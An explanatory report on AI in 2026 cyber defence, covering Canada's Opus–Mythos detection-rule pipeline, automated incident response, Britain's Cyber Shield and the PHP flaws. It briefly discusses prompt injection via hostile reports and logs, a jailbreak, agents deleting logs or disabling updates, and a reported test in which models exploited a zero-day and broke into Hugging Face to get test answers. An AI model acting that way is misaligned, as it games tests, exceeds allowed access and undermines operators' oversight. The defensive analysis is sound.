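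Agencies must first know which devices they have. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that by September 2026, two years after the deadline, 15 of 22 agencies had made a first inventory of such equipment and only seven met all of OMB's requirements. The housing department's new inventory system found more than 160 devices that the old one had not reported. NASA officials told GAO that searching for devices automatically carries risks, because tools that send queries across a network can disrupt sensitive systems.

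The maturity percentages can be misleading. An agency can't accurately calculate its share of inventoried assets if it doesn't know how many assets it has. Even with a perfect count, it could reach 90% by connecting its office computers and leaving out the equipment that is hardest to log. Attackers already favour such gaps. Mandiant found that the intruders who stayed longest often hid in edge devices, which connect a network to the outside world and typically lack standard monitoring.

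Henderson sees a similar danger in setting priorities by risk, because agencies may stop watching vulnerable systems they have classed as less important. He argues that every system needs some basic record of activity. If a device can't provide one, an agency can monitor the network around it, isolate it or replace it. A separate CISA directive from February 2026 already requires agencies to inventory and remove internet-facing devices that their makers no longer support.

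## Canada's test of AI for writing detection rules

To search a log for signs of an attack, software needs a detection rule that describes those signs. Analysts usually take between several hours and a week to write one. In summer 2026, Canada's cyber agency reported that two AI models working together had done the same work in under an hour.

The agency's Frontier AI Lab, which brings together people from government, universities and industry, connected the models in a pipeline, a chain of automated steps. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* describes the pipeline and one trial of it.

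### What a detection rule does

In the earlier example of the payroll clerk's account, a rule might raise an alert whenever an account logs in from an unfamiliar address and copies more than 1,000 files within ten minutes. An attacker who copies 900 files would not trigger it. Lowering the limit to 100 would catch that attacker but also flag employees who back up their folders from a hotel. Every rule involves this trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, and a team that gets too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts about real attacks.

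Detection engineering is the work of writing and testing detection rules. An analyst studies an attack to learn what traces it leaves, then writes logic that looks for them. The analyst reproduces the attack to check that the rule catches it, runs the rule on ordinary activity, and adds filters for the harmless events that set it off. The filters need care because they will also suppress alerts for attacks that resemble those events.

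The simplest rules look for "indicators of compromise", such as an internet address or a file that investigators have linked to an attacker. These indicators didn't reveal enough in July 2025, when Microsoft disclosed zero-days in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. According to the annual report of the Communications Security Establishment, the intelligence agency that includes the Cyber Centre, attackers had used custom code that ran only in memory, in some cases weeks before the disclosure. Rules about behaviour take more work to write, but they tend to last longer because changing what an attack has to do is harder than changing an address, which takes minutes.

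A detection rule can reveal that somebody has broken in during an exposure window, even when no patch exists, though it does not close the window. An agency can also use a new rule to search its old logs, as far back as it has kept them. Canada depends heavily on this kind of detection. In the year to March 2026, the Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents. It had identified 2,282 of them (71%) itself, and victims reported the rest. It has sensors on federal systems, in all three territories and in several provinces, so one good rule can help many organisations.

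### The seven steps

In security exercises, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. The lab used Claude Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic sells to the public, as the blue team and Mythos as the red team.

| Step | Model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read about the threat | Opus 4.8 | The model takes in an article, an incident report or an analyst's description |
| 2. Propose a rule | Opus 4.8 | It drafts searches that might reveal the attack and explains each one in plain language |
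| 3. Plan an attack | Mythos | It works out which machines, software and exploits a realistic test needs |
| 4. Build the lab | Mythos | It sets up test machines with the same security software as live networks |
| 5. Attack | Mythos | It carries out several versions of the attack |
| 6. Check the rule | Opus 4.8 | It tries the rule on records from the lab and from live networks |
| 7. Hand over the rule | Opus 4.8 | It converts the rule to the required format and sends it to an analyst with the evidence |

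If an attack gets past the rule in step 6, or harmless activity sets it off, the models repeat the earlier steps.

For the trial, the lab chose nine exploits from a public collection. Their targets included databases, web applications and a video tool. Many of the exploits made a program that normally does one narrow job start a command shell, which can run almost anything on the machine. A video converter rarely needs to do that, so the behaviour is a useful starting point for a detection rule.

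The pipeline had an easy start because the collection already contained working exploits. When no exploit is public, Mythos is supposed to write one. Testing this would be harder and more useful, since defenders most need a rule quickly when they know little about the attack.

#### Where a person decides

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes the process as needing "minimal human intervention", but people still make two important decisions. One is whether to run each attack in the lab. The pipeline draws up a plan, checks the target and waits for a user's approval, which is a sensible precaution because an attack on the wrong machine could do real damage.

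The second decision comes at the end, when an analyst receives the rule with its test results and supporting documents and can approve or change it before it joins the centre's collection. Analysts can also adjust the standing instructions that the models follow at each stage.

The final review has to catch deliberate manipulation as well as ordinary mistakes. The pipeline reads public reports, and attackers can publish them too. A misleading report, or one with hidden instructions for an AI model, might lead to a rule with a gap that the attacker can exploit. An analyst who checks the evidence has a fair chance of noticing the problem, but one who has many rules to approve in a short time may not.

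### What the trial found

The trial produced eight new rules for live use, and the lab says that it tested more than five variants of each attack technique.

It is unclear whether "under an hour" covers one rule or all eight, and whether it includes the analyst's review. After one of the attacks, the pipeline waited ten minutes for the records to arrive. If every variant needs the same wait and they run one after another, five variants take 50 minutes of waiting alone. The hour therefore more plausibly describes one rule, unless the lab ran many attacks at once. The figure for human analysts, several hours to a week, is the centre's general estimate for such work, not a measurement of people writing these eight rules.

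Even if the estimate is rough, a time saving of this size would matter, because AI can turn a patch into an exploit in as little as an hour. Writing a detection rule in an hour or two instead of a week could put it in place before many attacks start, rather than after they have ended.

#### Attacks that the first rule missed

The most detailed results concern a rule for detecting attacks on a flaw in libssh2, a component that programs use to make encrypted connections to other machines. Mythos tried five versions of the attack, including the original, and the first rule caught two of them.

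The first rule missed three of the five versions of the attack because it relied on details that an attacker could change. One differed from the original only superficially, another did much the same thing through a program that the rule did not cover, and the third achieved its aim without the behaviour that the rule was written to detect. The models then added three more signals from other traces of the attack, including its network connections, and the revised rule caught all five.

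This is good evidence that the first draft was weak and that an AI challenger can expose its weaknesses. The pipeline gave Mythos a description of the rule's logic and blind spots, an advantage that most real attackers lack.

It is much weaker evidence that the revised rule would catch a new variant. The models kept revising the rule until it caught these five, so a perfect score was the condition for stopping. A fair test would use variants from people or models that had no part in the revision, and it would need many of them. A rule that catches only 55% of new variants still has a 5% chance of catching five in a row:

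0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

For the same confidence that a rule catches at least 90%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. The pipeline's own summary lists one method of hiding that would still evade the revised rule.

#### Three days without a false alarm

The pipeline also ran the libssh2 rule on three days of records from live networks and got no false positives. That rules out a very noisy rule but not a moderately annoying one. If false alarms come at random, at a steady average rate, then

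chance of none in three days = e^(−3 × average false alarms per day)

A rule that gives one false alarm a week would pass this three-day test 65% of the time, but a 30-day test only about 1% of the time. A longer test would also include events that three days can easily miss, such as monthly maintenance.

The version of the rule that produced no false alarms in this check is apparently not the one that caught all five attacks. The lab describes running the check after the models had added the fifth of the rule's six signals. The sixth, which caught the last variant, came later, and the lab mentions no second check.

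The centre also published a simple sample rule for the same flaw, dated 13 July 2026 and marked "testing". It covers only the most obvious behaviour, a connection program starting a command shell, so an organisation that copies it should not expect it to match the revised rule's results.

#### What a stronger trial would measure

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security built the pipeline, chose the single test case and reported the results itself. The test had no comparison group, and the Centre gave no figures for how many rules analysts rejected or rewrote, or for how the eight rules have performed since. The article is the first in a planned series, and later ones may include some of this information. The test shows that the pipeline can produce plausible rules quickly, but not that the rules are as good as an experienced analyst's.

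A better trial would give the same threat reports to analysts working with the pipeline and to others working without it. Reviewers who did not know where each rule came from would judge the rules. The trial should measure the time spent on review, because a pipeline that writes a rule in an hour saves little time if an analyst needs a day to check it. It should also include reports without exploit code, and test both groups' rules on the same new attacks and the same month of ordinary activity.

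Testing the rules against attacks by a model that did not help write them would be especially informative. UK AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos Preview, has said it plans to use simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. AI-written rules could supply part of that monitoring.

Canada has since had a real intrusion that could serve as another test. On 30 November the government disclosed that over several weeks it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks, and it attributed the activity to attackers with AI-assisted tools. CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026) reports that the Defence Department temporarily took down a recruitment website and a trade permit portal also went offline. The attackers stole data, and the breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada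 Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).

It is unclear whether AI-written rules helped to detect the intruders. The Cyber Centre could test how useful such rules are by running the summer's rules that cover the relevant software on the intrusion logs, and by using the pipeline to write new rules from the first incident reports. The theft also shows that detection does not stop an attacker unless a person or an automated system acts on the alert in time.

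### How agencies get the models

Any agency can buy access to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos. Canada got access by joining Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. The announcement listed automated threat detection as one possible use of Mythos.

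Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed the same day that the government had access to the model through the Cyber Centre. Solomon said this would help defenders understand flaws and test systems. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* points out that Canada now relied on the will of an American company.

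Ten days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before it could supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic considered the evidence minor and disagreed with the order, but complied by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Opus 4.8 remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

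It is unclear whether Canada lost its access. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* notes that the order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, the older model that Project Glasswing's members used. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access. But The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the EU's ENISA was invited to join but then learned that it would not get access. Among Canadian reports, BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”* suggests that the suspension covered the model Canada was using, but does not distinguish between the versions. Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’* identifies Canada's model as Mythos 5, although the June expansion of Project Glasswing was for Mythos Preview.

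The restriction lasted 18 days. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. It then lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

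A similar order could disable the most valuable part of the Canadian pipeline, the step in which Mythos exposes gaps in the draft rules. Opus 4.8 could still draft rules, but without a challenger, the libssh2 rule might have gone to an analyst in the version that caught two of five attacks. The lab's sample rule dates from two weeks after the restriction ended, so the trial does not show how the pipeline would perform without Mythos.

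Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the order by calling for "redundancy and diversity" in AI (Dayanc, 2026, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*). The pipeline would then need a second model ready to play the attacker, with the number of gaps it finds measured in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an obvious candidate, but it comes from another American company that the US government could restrict. An open-weight model might find fewer gaps, but no supplier could switch it off.

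## Automated incident response

Once a detection rule raises an alert, someone still has to lock the stolen account or disconnect the infected machine, and later repair the damage. In automated response, software takes some of these steps, with or without a person's approval. Supporters argue that people are now too slow to approve each step, because AI lets attackers move within minutes. But the software could also lock accounts or shut down servers by mistake, or because an attacker has tricked it.

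### Four degrees of automation

Suppose the payroll clerk's account from the earlier example logs in from an unfamiliar address at 02:14 and starts copying files. Security software could respond in four ways:

| Degree | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Reports that the account looks stolen and suggests locking it | Decides, then locks the account by hand |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the lock and asks the analyst on duty | Approves or refuses |
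| Acts, but a person can overrule it | Locks the account at once and tells the analyst | Checks the case and unlocks the account if the software was wrong |
| Acts alone | Locks the account, resets the password and closes the case | Nothing at the time, though someone may review the case later |

If the clerk is only working late in a hotel, the first two degrees take up a few minutes of an analyst's time. With the third, the clerk also loses access until the analyst has checked. With the fourth, the clerk may have no access until the help desk opens, which could delay everyone's pay if the payroll is due that morning.

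The right degree of automation depends on the software, on whether the action can be undone, and on how much harm a mistake could do in the meantime. Unlocking an account takes seconds, but wiping the clerk's laptop is irreversible and may also destroy evidence. Disconnecting the payroll server is easy to reverse but could still do a lot of harm in an hour.

For a reversible action, the choice is between the damage an attacker does while the software waits for approval and the cost of acting wrongly. If p is the probability that the attack is real, acting at once is better when

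p × damage during the wait > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful action

which is the same as

p > cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + damage during the wait)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker would do $10,000 of damage during the wait for an analyst. If wrongly locking out the clerk costs $100, the software should lock the account even if the chance of a real attack is 1%. If wrongly disconnecting the server costs $40,000, the software should disconnect it only if the chance is at least 80%. If a quicker analyst cuts the damage during the wait to $1,000, these thresholds rise to 9% and 98%.

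The calculation optimistically assumes that the analyst would make the right decision at two in the morning. It also leaves out how staff would react. Software that locked accounts on a 1% suspicion would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and managers would probably switch it off.

### What the agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* has a similar rule without the arithmetic. Under it, software should act on its own only when the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible, and a person should approve any "high impact or state-changing" action. Australia released the guidance with Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* lists no American partner.

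Locking the clerk's account falls under both halves of the rule, because it is reversible but also changes the state of the system. Managers could reconcile the two halves by approving a type of action in advance, such as locking any ordinary employee's account for up to an hour, so that nobody has to approve each case.

The guidance covers the whole of an organisation's security work. Three of its headings concern attacks:

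| Heading | What software may do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Look for unusual traffic and behaviour, and filter out false alarms | Validate the findings |
| Respond | Piece together what happened, propose containment and run prepared responses | Review proposals in uncertain cases and oversee high-impact decisions |
| Recover | Start prepared repairs and check restored systems against a known good state | Approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as rolling back data |

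Most of this is advice to a human analyst, which is the first degree of automation. For example, AI-written detection rules would fit under "Detect". Under "Respond", software can also draft updates for executives, which the response team checks before sending.

The most ambitious proposal is to have software run several "playbooks", or prepared lists of response steps, at the same time and at machine speed. This would help most when an attacker breaks into many systems at once. A team of three can handle one stolen account carefully, but not 50 in the same hour.

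#### Questions for vendors

Two appendices list questions to ask companies that sell AI security tools. These come with notes on what a good answer would contain, unlike New Zealand's questions for executives. One question is whether the tool measurably shortens the time to detect and respond to attacks, and buyers should insist on figures from real use. Others cover which features work today, how the tool flags uncertain results, who is accountable for its mistakes, what happens if it fails, and how the vendor prevents automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it.

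The agencies give no such figures themselves, so buyers have no official benchmark for judging a vendor's answer. The agencies' questions also treat false positives as a single measure, but a false alarm that disconnects a server causes an outage, which is worse than sending an analyst a needless message. Buyers should ask for separate false positive rates for alerts and for automated actions.

The agencies also advise organisations to test a tool on their own systems, using incomplete data and simulated attacks, before relying on it. One test should cover how the team would carry on if the tool stopped working.

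### The dangers of a powerful agent

Unlike a playbook, which follows fixed steps, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. It can therefore deal with situations nobody planned for, but its actions are harder to predict. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and the other Five Eyes agencies released the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

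Containing an attack is rarely either of those. An agent that can lock any account needs many of an administrator's permissions, and one that investigates intrusions may see confidential files. A strict reading of the May guidance rules out most uses of agents in incident response, except to advise people. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is more permissive but refers readers to the stricter guidance. An organisation can follow both by letting an agent investigate and recommend while a simpler playbook carries out the few preapproved actions.

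#### Too much access

The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs patches and has permission to change files throughout a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because it has permission to do so and does not check whether this employee should be able to order the deletion.

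An agent that made the same mistake during an attack could destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, using temporary credentials for powerful actions, and keeping agents from changing logs. A person should review any request to delete records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

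The agencies suggest requiring several AI agents to agree before a moderately risky action is taken, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all use the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

#### Unclear records

The actions of AI agents can be hard to investigate after an incident. One agent may plan a task, another look up information and a third carry it out, each leaving a partial record. The same request can produce different actions on different occasions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if an attacker takes over a trusted agent, the agent's actions may look legitimate in the logs.

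If a company's payroll server goes offline during an attack, investigators need to know whether the intruder or the company's own software disconnected it, because that determines how cautiously they reconnect it. Recording each action the software takes, along with the alert that prompted it, would help them find out.

#### Untrusted inputs

Like Canada's detection pipeline, a security agent may read a phishing email or other text in which an attacker has hidden instructions. This technique is called prompt injection. The Australian-led guidance on cyber defence tells organisations to take precautions even when they feed logs to an AI system, because attackers can influence what a log records.

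An attacker could also use automated response against its owner without giving it any instructions. If the attacker made many innocent accounts look stolen, the software could lock out the people who would respond to the attack. Defenders could contain the damage by limiting how many accounts the software can lock in an hour without human approval, or by exempting the security team's emergency accounts.

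#### Agents that exceed their task

An agent may also do something harmful that nobody asked for. The agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to keep a system running without restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day during a test, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to find the answers to the test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests.

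OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour, so the case does not show how often a defensive agent would exceed its task in ordinary use. But it shows that a capable agent may find a way around a barrier its operators trusted. After the incident, Australia advised monitoring agents while they work and having a way to stop them and reverse their actions. Britain's NCSC also wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

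Stopping a defensive agent in the middle of an attack is riskier than stopping a chatbot, because the company's staff have to take over at once and may have had little recent practice. The person with the authority to stop the agent also has to be on duty. The NCSC advises deciding who will have that authority before deployment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

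### Are people too slow?

Attackers' use of AI became much better documented during 2026. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that, as of July, the NCSC had not detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems. On 30 November, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use AI models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the victims included federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA did not say how many incidents there were. It found that the tools used familiar techniques on familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations.

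John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen passwords and other credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He argued that defenders cannot answer these intrusions "with only human-speed processes". Elastic sells software for this work, and the average does not show how many attackers were slower. But if eight minutes is at all typical, an analyst who takes half an hour to approve locking an account will often be too late.

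#### Where the time goes

Approval is only part of the delay:

time to contain an attack = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

The argument for automation is strongest in organisations that already detect attacks quickly. If a detection rule raises an alert after one minute, the analyst takes 30 minutes to decide, and the lock takes one minute, containment takes 32 minutes with approval and two without. Saving that half hour makes almost no difference when it takes 14 days to notice an intruder, the median in Mandiant's figures for 2025. Organisations that detect attacks slowly should improve their detection first.

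An organisation can also speed up the decision to contain an attack without automating it. CISA recommends naming the people authorised to make that decision. An analyst with the authority to lock an account might need two minutes, while one who has to wake a manager for approval might need an hour.

CISA's tests support this advice. ExecutiveGov describes two organisations that CISA's red team attacked. At the second, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion. After CISA let the red team start from inside the network, the security team intercepted some of its activity. One of CISA's main lessons was that internal divisions and administrative friction slow down the response. The test shows that people can respond effectively when their organisation does not hinder them. It doesn't show how well software would do, and an attacker using AI might have moved faster than the red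 team.

In an incident report, Britain's AI Security Institute identified human review as critical to limiting the damage in a test involving AI agents, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*.

#### Automatic defences that need no agent

The NCSC published its advice on agentic attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. The agency expects AI agents to eventually become the best defence against these attacks, but thinks they will take time to mature. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the measures it recommends in the meantime, several of which work automatically.

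Rate limiting restricts how many requests an account can make in a given time. Software already does this without human involvement. Full automation is suitable here because a mistake usually means only a short wait for a legitimate user, while an AI tool that depends on thousands of rapid attempts loses much of its advantage.

Another is the honeytoken, a piece of bait, such as a fake password, that no legitimate user has reason to use. If somebody uses it, a real attack is very likely. In the earlier calculation, that would justify an immediate response even where a mistake would be disruptive, such as disconnecting the payroll server, which had an 80% threshold. A better signal can therefore make automation safer even if the AI doesn't improve.

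#### The cost of a wrong response

Speed matters less when the response could do as much harm as the attack. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, gives industrial, medical and public-sector systems as examples. If software wrongly disconnects a hospital's records system, doctors lose access to patients' histories just as they would in a ransomware attack. Chris Cardran of Splunk, which sells security monitoring, says in MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* that people should stay involved wherever an automated response could disrupt a network.

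The claim that people are too slow is therefore true of only some actions. Waiting half an hour to lock the clerk's account could let the attacker take every file. But once the software has locked it, a person usually has time to decide whether to wipe the laptop or restore the server. An organisation can automate the lock, which is reversible, and require human approval for the later steps.

This conclusion is based more on reasoning and attackers' speed than on trials of automated containment. Neither joint guidance document gives figures for how often such systems stop an attack or lock out the wrong person. A useful trial would measure both, along with the damage done before containment, and compare the software with analysts who had authority to act immediately.

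### Britain's red and blue agents

Britain plans to build automated defence on a national scale. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC published details of Cyber Shield, a programme it is developing with the government's technology department. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in important systems, and "blue" agents would detect intruders, contain them and repair the damage at machine speed. The Record reports that the agents would run under the control of the organisations that own the systems. A hospital, for example, could presumably forbid them from disconnecting its records system.

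Futurescot lists six capabilities that Cyber Shield needs, some of which still require research. They include AI that owners can trust to make safe changes to live systems, agents that cooperate across organisations, and automatic nationwide blocking of malicious domains. The NCSC intends to start by finding vulnerabilities and threats, then move towards automatic repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

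| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Exists | Two government pilots that have helped staff find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities and detect possible threats |
| Funded | £60 million for Cyber Shield's first phase, and £70 million for an NCSC centre that will help find and reduce the country's exposure |
| Intended | Agents that contain attacks and repair systems across critical infrastructure |

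The figures for the pilots come from WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The pilots resemble the work of red (attacking) agents more than blue (defending) ones, and they do not show that software can safely contain an attack. AI-written patches would belong to the later repair stage.

The £60 million comes from the October 2026 Budget. It includes a £25 million fund for British innovation, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and the government will explore a regulatory "sandbox" to help deploy new technology. A separate £40 million will pay for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, quotes a minister as saying that Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas". Canada's reliance on foreign technology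 became a problem when the United States restricted Anthropic's models.

It is still unclear which of the four degrees of automation the blue agents will use. James Mackay of the training company MetaCompliance said after the Budget that nobody yet knew when the tools would arrive or how much they would do without human oversight.

#### Starting with the safest actions

In the spring, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) were fairly hopeful. Their joint post on AI for defence, which AISI summarised, described foundations that organisations could build now to "retain a defender advantage" as AI improved. By September the NCSC was less confident. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that automated defence might struggle to keep up with attacks.

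Chismon's explanation was mainly that defenders have to persuade the people who run a system that a change will not disrupt it, whereas attackers need an exploit to work and rarely mind breaking something. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the NCSC's proposed solution, a framework for estimating how risky each defensive action is. Under this framework, organisations should first automate the least risky actions, which often involve advising a person instead of changing a system.

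It is difficult to prove that an action is low-risk. Chismon suggested research into whether AI could analyse a program and establish every network connection it could make. If the payroll server provably needs only three connections, software can block all the others without interrupting pay. With such a proof, a mistake would do almost no harm, which would justify acting without approval more than a modest improvement in detection would.

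#### A national system's mistakes

Sharing defences across the country would let one organisation's discovery protect the rest, but it would also spread errors. If a single company wrongly blocks a harmless domain, only its own staff lose access, whereas the same mistake by Cyber Shield could cut off everyone in Britain. An action that is safe to automate in one company may therefore need a person's approval nationally, even if it is just as easy to undo. Trying each block on a few networks first would reduce the risk but slightly delay protection for the rest.

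The timetable is a more immediate problem. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, aims to have the national capability operating within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Its director announced the plan in May 2026, which sets the target at 2031. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, by late 2028. Even if the programme meets its deadline, operators may face these attacks for more than two years with ordinary security and whatever automation they can buy or build.

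### The American exercise

The US government planned a tabletop exercise for early November 2026 to rehearse its response to AI-enabled attacks. Participants would talk through an imagined attack without touching real systems. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the exercise was to bring together agencies' chief information security officers and the directors of their security operations centres.

An earlier exercise with more than 60 participants examined how agencies would cope with faster attacks on a larger scale. FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’* reports that Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, concluded that teams from different agencies could no longer respond to a massive incident by exchanging emails, phone calls and PDF files. Duffy also wanted security chiefs to be able to make strategic decisions immediately. Both changes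 would shorten the parts of the response that depend on people.

In October, Duffy said agencies should use AI now to make better decisions quickly, so that they can "slowly move and migrate" to machines responding to machines, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. A new working group is developing rules for this.

The government does not appear to have published the outcome of the November exercise by early December, and it is unclear whether the exercise took place as planned. A discussion could show that two agencies each expected the other to disconnect a shared system, but not whether software would have disconnected the right one. CISA's real incidents could provide better evidence if the agency published how long each one took to notice, decide on and contain. Other organisations could then see how much of the delay came from waiting for approval.

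## The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that most of the world's websites rely on, told administrators to prepare for an urgent update the next day. The update fixed two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. Researchers had used AI to work out how to exploit them, and several governments took websites offline until they could install the fix. Attackers then made millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but very few break-ins have been confirmed, mostly in security products that contain PHP.

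### What the flaws allowed

PHP runs on the web server, where it builds pages, processes forms and queries databases. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) cites W3Techs data showing PHP on 69.7% of the websites whose server-side language W3Techs could identify. WordPress and Drupal, which many organisations use to publish their sites, depend on PHP.

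The flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are both errors in how PHP manages memory after something goes wrong. The first can occur when PHP runs out of memory partway through a request. In the second, PHP keeps using data from an earlier request after releasing the memory that held it. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), an attacker could use either flaw to run code on a server without logging in. Both score 9.2 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. Because the errors are in PHP itself, a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no errors.

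### Twelve days to an exploit, 71 to a patch

A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, so clearer problems took priority. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), the security team then considered several fixes, some of which could have broken existing programs, but could not agree on one. The Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure", according to The Standard's *PHP developers issue updates to fix vulnerabilities*.

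The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request. On 11 August one of its researchers used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to show that the old problem could let an attacker run code. OpenAI's researchers reported the same cause that day. Another security company, Wiz, started a separate investigation on 19 August and reported its findings five days later.

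AI clearly helped find the flaws, but it is harder to say how much. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison between developers who could not resolve the problem in two years and AI-assisted researchers who could exploit it within two weeks. This comparison overstates AI's contribution, because the developers had other work and the auditors were looking specifically for ways to attack. A person also chose where the model should look, according to the consultant Daniel Card. Wiz's researchers gave a more informative assessment, saying that the exploit needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI had made it much easier.

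Three teams reported ways to exploit PHP within two weeks of each other, so an attacker might well have found one too. Tom's Hardware raises the objection that the flaws might have been harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them, but that would be reassuring only if attackers had no access to similar models.

Calif found an exploitable flaw in 12 days, but the patch came 71 days later, even though the Foundation made the repair its top priority. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Since July the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or described problems it could not reproduce. Claude Mythos and an OpenAI tool helped check reports, but people made every decision and worked on every patch, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador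 PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

### How the secret got out

The PHP developers had planned to release the patch on 22 October. On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. A consultant had posted them on the forum Hacker News after a contact said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). The developers brought the release forward to 21 October and announced the new timing.

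In another leak, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. According to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026), the security company Chainguard then released software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October. Attackers could therefore study the fix for more than six hours before most administrators could install it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but said that attackers had already been trying to exploit the flaws, according to 24 часа's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. Amazon's records partly support this. Its honeypots had received several attempts that morning, starting at about 02:00, but Amazon could not tell whether these would have worked against real systems. Chainguard's release did give attackers a fix to study.

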